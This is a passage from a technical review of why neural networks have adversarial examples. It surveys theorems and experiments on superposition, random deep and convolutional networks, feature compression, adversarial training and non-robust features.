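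An attacker can exploit superposition by activating many features slightly at once. Without superposition, the weights that restore the first feature are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and a perturbation proportional to this vector makes all the small terms add up. If 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 hidden units, the weight vector has length √(100/20), or about 2.2. Before the ReLU, a perturbation of a given length can then change the restored feature 2.2 times as much as without superposition. The squared change is 5 times as large, which is the number of features per hidden unit.

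Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per hidden unit. They calculated the attacks from the weights because gradient attacks often failed when the features were so rare that nearly all the ReLUs were off.

This resembles the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li, which adversarial training could remove with little downside. Here, though, the interference comes from a shortage of hidden units, and removing it would mean storing fewer features. More data would not help, since superposition remains the best solution even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the fragility of practical networks is due to superposition.

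### Testing whether interference is the cause

The 2022 experiment varied how rarely features were active, which changes both the amount of superposition and the inputs used to measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. With the original attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a stronger gradient attack, vulnerability still rose with superposition overall, but it dropped sharply where the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

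Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by adding adversarial training across the same range of sparsity levels, which lowered both vulnerability and their measure of superposition. Comparing two networks trained at the same sparsity removes the problem of the changing inputs. But the measure is based on the sum of the squared weights, so shrinking every weight by 10 per cent lowers it by 19 per cent without changing any angle between features. Part of the reduction may come from smaller weights, since they observed that the networks had strikingly similar arrangements before and after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

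In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a classification task. Each class has its own group of input coordinates, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum, so the true label is easy to compute after any perturbation. The network has two layers of weights, no activation function, and fewer hidden units than classes.

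A network with two hidden units and four classes is enough to show the effect. Each class corresponds to one input coordinate, and the largest coordinate determines the true class. The network represents classes 1 and 3 by opposite directions along the first hidden unit and classes 2 and 4 by opposite directions along the second, so its class scores are x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) belongs to class 1, which scores 0.4 against 0.3 for class 2. A perturbation of length 0.052 changes the input to (0.474, 0.426, 0.126, 0.074), which lowers the first score to 0.348 and raises the second to 0.352. The network now predicts class 2, although x₁ is still the largest coordinate. With four hidden units, the network could copy the four inputs, and its prediction would change only when the true class did, at a distance of 0.071.

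Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation for such a network from its weights and compared it with the perturbation PGD found. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes and two hidden units, and 0.92 for 90 classes and 30 hidden units. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition in particular, because PGD on any linear network would follow nearly the same direction, whether or not the features interfere.

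Their result on transfer is more informative. When the features were uncorrelated, independently trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Correlations between the features led the networks to similar arrangements, and up to 98 per cent of attacks transferred. This agrees with the theorems, in which networks share only the adversarial directions that come from the data.

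Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis studied the image classifier ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which try to express a layer's activity as a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed this activity more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which also measures features with sparse autoencoders, reports that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features while making a network more robust. Whether the number rises or falls depends on the task's difficulty and the network's capacity. Both studies rely on indirect measures, because nobody knows the true features of an image classifier.

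### What the designs can separate

The experiments differ in how much they can say about causes.

| Experiment | What changed between runs | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, PDF files | type of classifier | capacity and shape of the boundary |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, digits | type of classifier | capacity and shape of the boundary |
| Gilmer and colleagues, quadratic network | number of training examples | nothing |
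| Elhage and colleagues, toy models | sparsity of the features | the inputs under attack |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | adversarial training or not | size of the weights |
| Stevinson and colleagues, transfer | correlation between features | the inputs under attack |

The sphere experiment is the cleanest, but its solution, more training examples, doesn't carry over to the clustered data of the theorems. On the spheres, more examples removed the adversarial examples, which exist there only where the classifier makes errors on the data themselves. Enough data can eliminate those errors. In the cluster model, the attack moves inputs to regions with hardly any data, so additional examples seldom correct the network there. Li and colleagues still found feature averaging with 50,000 examples from ten clusters.

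Widening the networks of Vardi and colleagues made almost no difference to their robustness, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for every width. Superposition would suggest otherwise, since a wider network has room to keep its features apart and so should be safer. Stevinson and colleagues themselves call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

Their definition also distinguishes it from feature averaging by requiring that each feature be approximately recoverable from the hidden units. An averaging neuron gives the same output for every cluster of its class, so one cannot tell from that output which cluster an input came from. Averaging also occurred in the ten-neuron network of Li and colleagues, which had no shortage of hidden units.

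## Whether the results carry over to deeper networks

Theorems now cover deep networks with random weights and fully connected or convolutional layers. No theorem like that of Vardi and colleagues appears to exist for trained networks with more than one hidden layer, so the evidence for those comes from simplified models and experiments.

### Random weights at a fixed depth

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number h of hidden layers and no biases. Every weight is Gaussian, with variance equal to 1 over the width of the previous layer. They proved that, with high probability, one gradient step flips the sign of the output at any given input x. The step has length at most of order Cʰ‖x‖/√d, for some constant C.

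The proof follows the same three steps as for one hidden layer, and the first two hardly change. At a given input, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, an input of length √d gives an output about as large as the gradient's length. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore about 1 at any depth, but depth changes how far from x the estimate is accurate.

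To control this, Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient between x and a nearby input as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains only the neurons that switch in that layer, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before and after it. They then have to show that every term is small for all nearby inputs at once, and the narrowest layers affect this step in two ways.

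Suppose an input with 10,000 coordinates and length 100 enters a first layer of 100 neurons. The 100 numbers wᵢ·x form a vector of length about 10, and a perturbation of length 1 can change this vector by up to 1.1, or 11 per cent. With 10,000 neurons, the vector has length about 100, and the same perturbation can change it by at most 2 per cent. When a layer is narrow, the gradient is therefore provably nearly constant only over a shorter distance. In the theorem, this distance is the square root of the narrowest width divided by a power of a logarithm.

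A narrow layer also reduces the number of points the proof has to check. Like Bubeck and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues check a fine grid of perturbed inputs, and the number of grid points is exponential in the dimension. For inputs of dimension 10,000, the grid has about exp(10,000) points, and a layer of 100 neurons behaves unusually too often for the proof to cover them all. But everything after that layer depends only on its 100 outputs, so the proof can start a new grid there with only about exp(100) points. It does this at every layer that is narrower than all the layers before it.

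Daniely and Schacham's result required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues allowed widths to grow or shrink along the network, as long as none was exponentially larger than another. Montanari and Wu later removed the restrictions on width, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

The proof of the 2021 theorem requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, with exponent 240h. With two hidden layers of equal width and the unspecified constant set to 1, each layer would need about 10^1,900 neurons. The theorem explains why random deep networks are fragile, but it gives no usable quantitative bound for real networks.

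### Very deep random networks keep one sign

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the result fails if the depth grows fast enough with d. A random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in angle. If two inputs are at an angle θ (in radians), a very wide layer turns them into outputs at an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the following angles.

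| Hidden layers | Two perpendicular inputs | Two opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 180° |
| 1 | 71° | 90° |
| 2 | 60° | 71° |
| 10 | 29° | 31° |
| 100 | 5° | 5° |
| 1,000 | 0.5° | 0.5° |

After 1,000 layers, even two opposite inputs produce vectors that point in almost the same direction, though their lengths may differ. The last layer then gives them almost the same output.

A robustness result has to cover every input on the sphere, because an attacker could choose any of them, so the theorem requires far more layers. If the depth is at least d³ and every layer is wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 any two outputs on the unit sphere differ by at most C√(log d / d) of their size. For d = 10,000 and C = 1, that is about 3 per cent. The output therefore has the same sign over the whole sphere. Rescaling an input only rescales the output, so the sign is the same at every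 nonzero input, and there are no adversarial examples.

This seems to conflict with the first-order estimate, which still puts the boundary at a distance of about 1. The gradient of such a network is as long as before, and it points mostly away from x. But neurons switch after such a tiny move that the gradient changes before the output has changed much. The output on the sphere is like a plateau covered with very fine ripples, which are steep but extremely low.

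The theorem is of little use as a defence because with d = 10,000 it needs a trillion layers, and the resulting network gives every input the same answer. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how fragility declines between a fixed depth and a depth of d³, a range that includes practical networks with hundreds of layers.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer treats its input as a grid of positions, each holding several numbers called channels, and applies the same small set of weights around every position. It has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size, so the earlier proofs do not cover it. Let q be the number of channels and N the number of positions, so that d = qN.

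Amit Daniely proved in 2025 that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks (*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*). The simplest case is an activation like the hyperbolic tangent, for which σ(−t) = −σ(t), so a network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x).

Daniely considers all the inputs produced by applying the same rotation to the q numbers at every position. If q is even, reversing the sign of the whole input is one of these rotations, so the output is positive for exactly half of the rotated inputs and negative for the other half, leaving aside any with output zero. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every rotated input is then close to one whose output has the opposite sign. The original input is no more likely to be an exception than any other rotated input, because rotating the input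 has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, and all rotations of those weights are equally likely.

This argument assumes nothing about the later layers except that their activations are odd, so it works at any depth. It does not apply to very deep ReLU networks because their outputs at x and −x can have the same sign.

With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), the guaranteed perturbation is at most

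τr / √(q − 2)

times as long as the input. The number r is 1 if all positions contain multiples of the same vector, and it can be as small as 1/√min(q, N) if the positions differ strongly. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and treat each of its 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels as one position, which gives q = 768. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the bound is about 4 per cent of the image's length if the patches are random and 35 per cent if they are all alike. Patches of real photographs have much in common, so the useful figure is probably well above 4 per cent. If every pixel is its own position, with three colour values, the bound exceeds the length of the image.

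For ReLU networks, Daniely proves a similar theorem at any constant depth. Neither theorem provides a way of finding the perturbation.

Daniely and Idan Mehalel filled this gap in February 2026 with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. If no entry of the input exceeds 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length flips the output with probability at least 0.95. When most entries are not close to zero, the input has length of order √d, so the ratio of the step's length to the input's is of order 1/√d. This is essentially the smallest possible order, because flipping even a random linear classifier requires a ratio at least this large.

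The main difficulty is showing that no perturbation grows much as it passes through a layer. A layer with 100 by 100 positions and 64 channels corresponds to a matrix with 640,000 rows and columns, but the matrix contains relatively few independent random numbers. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies, as in Fourier analysis. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the matrix breaks into blocks with at most 128 rows and columns, and standard results on random matrices apply to each block.

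This proof requires constant depth and a smooth activation, which rules out the ReLU but not smooth versions of it. It also limits how much the number of channels may grow from one layer to the next, and requires every layer, including the input, to have at least on the order of log N channels. For N = 10,000 positions and a constant of 1, that is more than nine channels, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs with three colour channels per pixel. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for the ReLU.

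### The missing step for trained networks

Convergence to KKT points extends to deep homogeneous ReLU networks and to some networks with residual connections. *ImpMIA* (2025) states the multi-class version and uses the KKT conditions to infer which examples a network was trained on. It reports that the conditions are useful in practice even for architectures the theory doesn't cover. Deep networks thus seem to keep a relationship between weights and training data similar to the one the depth-two proof relies on.

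The step that does not extend is the one from KKT points to fragility. At a KKT point of a deep network, the weight vector of neuron i in the first layer is

wᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼyⱼgᵢⱼxⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is the rate at which the output on example j rises with the input to neuron i. With one hidden layer, gᵢⱼ is the output weight aᵢ if the neuron is active, so it never has the opposite sign to aᵢ. Vardi and colleagues could therefore divide the neurons into positive and negative ones and show that a step along Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ moves each group in the harmful direction.

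With a second hidden layer, a neuron in the first can raise the output on one example and lower it on another. Suppose it feeds two neurons in the next layer, whose output weights are +1 and −1. If one example activates only the first and another activates only the second, gᵢⱼ has opposite signs for the two examples. The step along Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ may then raise or lower the neuron's input, and the proof does not control the total effect.

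The depth-two theorem is hard to apply to the last hidden layer of a deeper network, because it needs that layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, to be nearly perpendicular. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their inner products tend to be large. In a random network, one layer turns perpendicular inputs into outputs with a cosine of 0.32, and at that cosine the theorem's condition allows only about one training example. Even if the condition held, an attacker can change only the image, and would still need a small change to the image that produces the required change in that layer's inputs.

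The results on data in a subspace come closer to extending to deeper networks. However many layers follow the first, training never changes its weights in directions orthogonal to the subspace. The slope in those directions is still a random combination of these unchanged weights, which fits the three-layer experiment of Melamed and colleagues. A proof would need a lower bound on how strongly the trained later layers respond to changes in the first layer's output. In the depth-two theorem, that bound follows from keeping the output weights fixed.

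Daniely's 2025 paper on convolutional networks reviews earlier theorems, and those for trained networks all concern depth two. Bartlett and colleagues asked in 2021 whether trained deep networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones, and that question is still open in general.

### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation meant to hold at any depth. They argue that a network withstands perturbations only 1/√d as long as those withstood by the classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest example.

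Their simplest theorem covers d random Gaussian inputs, each with d coordinates and its own class. The network is linear, with any number of layers but no activation function, and its i-th output is exactly 1 on input i and 0 on the others. With d = 10,000, the inputs are about 141 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest input withstands perturbations up to about 70.

The network's i-th output must be zero on the 9,999 other inputs, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction. A random input of length 100 has a component of typical size 1 along any one direction, and the i-th output depends only on this component. An attacker can remove it, and create the corresponding component of another class, with a perturbation of length about 2. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a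 small part of what distinguishes the input from the others.

The theorem depends heavily on having as many examples as dimensions. With only 5,000 examples, each input has a component of length about 71 perpendicular to all the others. The smallest-weight linear network that fits these examples has boundaries about 50 from each input, compared with 71 for the nearest-example classifier. The factor of 1/√d is therefore a property of linear networks that fit exactly as many random examples as there are dimensions. The proof does not depend on how the networks were trained.

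Gao and colleagues also study 2ᵈ inputs of the form Az, where A is a random Gaussian matrix and z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The last entry of z is the label. A linear network that outputs the label can use only the part of A's last column that is perpendicular to the other columns, so a perturbation of constant length again fools it. But with d = 10,000, the inputs have length about 10,000, and flipping the label entry moves an input by only about 200. By the standard used for the depth-two theorems, no classifier can be robust on such data, because each input is within about 2 per cent of its own length of an input from the opposite class.

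For non-linear networks, the argument is first-order. Let θ now be the angle between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient has about the same length at all relevant points, a step along the gradient need only be |cos θ| times as long as a step towards that example. Gao and colleagues get the factor 1/√d by assuming that the gradients and the difference between the examples are independent random vectors, which for a trained network is close to assuming the conclusion.

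The formula describes feature averaging well. With 100 perpendicular clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the gradient of the averaging network has a cosine of 0.14 with the direction to the nearest centre of the other class. The halfway point to that centre is 71 away, and 0.14 × 71 = 10, which is the true distance to the boundary. But the ratio in this case depends on the number of clusters, not on d. The formula fails for the toy network without biases. A perturbation of length 2.8 flips that network's output, although its gradient at a training input has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction to the nearest opposite example, which would suggest a fairly robust network. Under the perturbation, thousands of neurons switch on at once and the gradient becomes about 70 times as long.

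### Testing compression, from 12 coordinates to ImageNet

Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on the inputs Az with d = 12. Of 50 runs, 20 fitted the data perfectly. In 18 of those, the weights pointed in the predicted direction, and the average |cos θ| was 0.36, compared with a predicted 0.33. Depth-two ReLU networks on similar data gave about 0.33. With 17 coordinates, an attack on a ReLU network succeeded at 15 per cent of half the distance to the opposite example, and |cos θ| was also 0.15. These results support the first-order formula, but 12 to 17 coordinates are too few to show much about how fragility grows with dimension.

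For MNIST, Gao and colleagues used a six-layer convolutional network and five images of the digit 7. They erased enough of each 7's upper-left stroke that the network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the original and altered images as the perturbation a good classifier should withstand. Attacks succeeded at 25 to 82 per cent of that length, while |cos θ| at the original image was between 0.22 and 0.33. In the worst case, the perturbation predicted from the cosine was only a third as long as the one the attack found. Predictions that used the gradient along the whole path between the original and altered images were closer for most of the five. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack may not have found the shortest perturbation.

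On ImageNet, they attacked one deep network, Inception-ResNet-v2, on four photographs of English springers, and compared each with the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. The attacks succeeded with perturbations of 6 to 8 per cent of half the distance between the two photographs, and the path formula predicted 3 to 8 per cent.

This agreement in order of magnitude is less informative than it looks. Half the distance between two unrelated photographs is a poor measure of how large a perturbation an ideal classifier could withstand, because the nearest photograph in pixel distance often shows a different subject. The cosines at the photographs themselves were between 0.0004 and 0.0022 in absolute value, while two random vectors at this network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels have a typical cosine of 0.002. The measurements therefore show that the gradient is unrelated to the difference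 between two particular photographs, which one would expect of almost any classifier, robust or not.

There is separate evidence that trained deep networks compress their inputs. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that the last hidden layer of a ReLU network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes varied in only two directions over the training images. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation, the layer varied in more directions, but still far fewer than it had neurons. However, any two-class classifier has to reduce an image to a single number, including the robust networks for clustered data, so compression alone does not distinguish fragile networks from robust ones. Which directions survive also matters, and Gao and colleagues list the extension to realistic training as future work.

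### Adversarial training needs width or shortcuts

Adversarial training can make depth-two networks robust, but it can make deeper networks impossible to train. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) analysed this in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* using mean field theory, which treats the values in each layer of a very wide random network as Gaussian and tracks their variance from layer to layer. Their training loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest change in the output that a perturbation of the allowed size can cause.

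In a ReLU network whose weights have variance σ² divided by the width, each layer multiplies the squared length of the backpropagated gradient by σ²/2. Starting with σ² = 2 makes this factor 1, which is why ordinary training can work in very deep networks. The adversarial term grows with this factor, so training on it steadily shrinks the weights and pushes the factor below 1.

The effect builds up with depth. Kumano and colleagues count a network as trainable only if the squared gradient shrinks by no more than a set factor, for example 10,000, between the last layer and the first. A 20-layer network stays within that limit if each layer multiplies the squared gradient by at least 0.63, while a 100-layer network needs at least 0.91 per layer. Widening the network slows the shrinking in proportion to the width.

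Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove the problem because the factor becomes 1 + σ²/2, which stays above 1 however small the weights get. Residual networks, the standard design for deep image classifiers, use these connections.

Experiments on MNIST agreed with the analysis. Under adversarial training, a 20-layer network without shortcuts could not fit its training data with 256 neurons per layer, but it could with 512. In ordinary training, networks of every depth and width that Kumano and colleagues tried reached high accuracy. They also estimate that a measure of network capacity falls during adversarial training at a rate proportional to the square of the depth, divided by the width. By that estimate, a network twice as deep must be four times as wide to lose capacity at the same rate.

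The theory assumes the weights are still close to random, so it describes only the early part of training. Kumano and colleagues report that width also strongly affected robustness after full training. In ordinary training of depth-two networks, by contrast, extra width made almost no difference to robustness.

Even when adversarial training makes a network robust on its training images, the network may not be robust on new ones. According to Kumano and colleagues' summary of earlier work, adversarial training typically lowers accuracy on unaltered images, needs more training data than ordinary training, and gives much higher robust accuracy on the training set than on the test set.

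### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a rival account that puts the cause in the data. It argues that image collections contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot recognise and a small perturbation can reverse. The second coordinate of the earlier striped data is an artificial example. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using such features. Separately trained networks would pick up many of the same ones, so the account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

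The strongest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels learned to classify unaltered images. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes.

The depth-two theorems on clusters are compatible with the experiment and suggest a different origin for the fragile features. In the clustered setting, the adversarial direction is a sum of cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. If one perturbs each input towards a randomly chosen class and relabels it as that class, only the perturbation predicts the label. A second network could learn the direction from these inputs and then classify unaltered ones correctly. Yet the data also contain robust features, since each cluster centre can serve as one. Li and colleagues describe their result as a case where networks provably learn non-robust features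 even though more robust ones exist. In their model, training creates the fragile feature by averaging robust ones.

If fragile features in the data were the only cause of adversarial examples, training on data without them should produce robust networks. Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial examples are not real features* (2023). According to Gao and colleagues, they found that networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. This is evidence that the data are not the only cause, but it is hard to be sure that a data set contains no fragile features, because nobody can list all the features of a photograph.

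Gao and colleagues argue that removing fragile features could do harm. In their model with inputs Az, the robust feature is the last column of A, and the fragile feature is the component of that column perpendicular to the other columns. Removing the fragile feature from the data would also damage the robust feature that contains it.

They also repeat the claim that defences based on the competing explanations "all end up broken without exception". This fits the history of defences tested only with attacks, but it can't apply to certified training, because its guarantees are proved.
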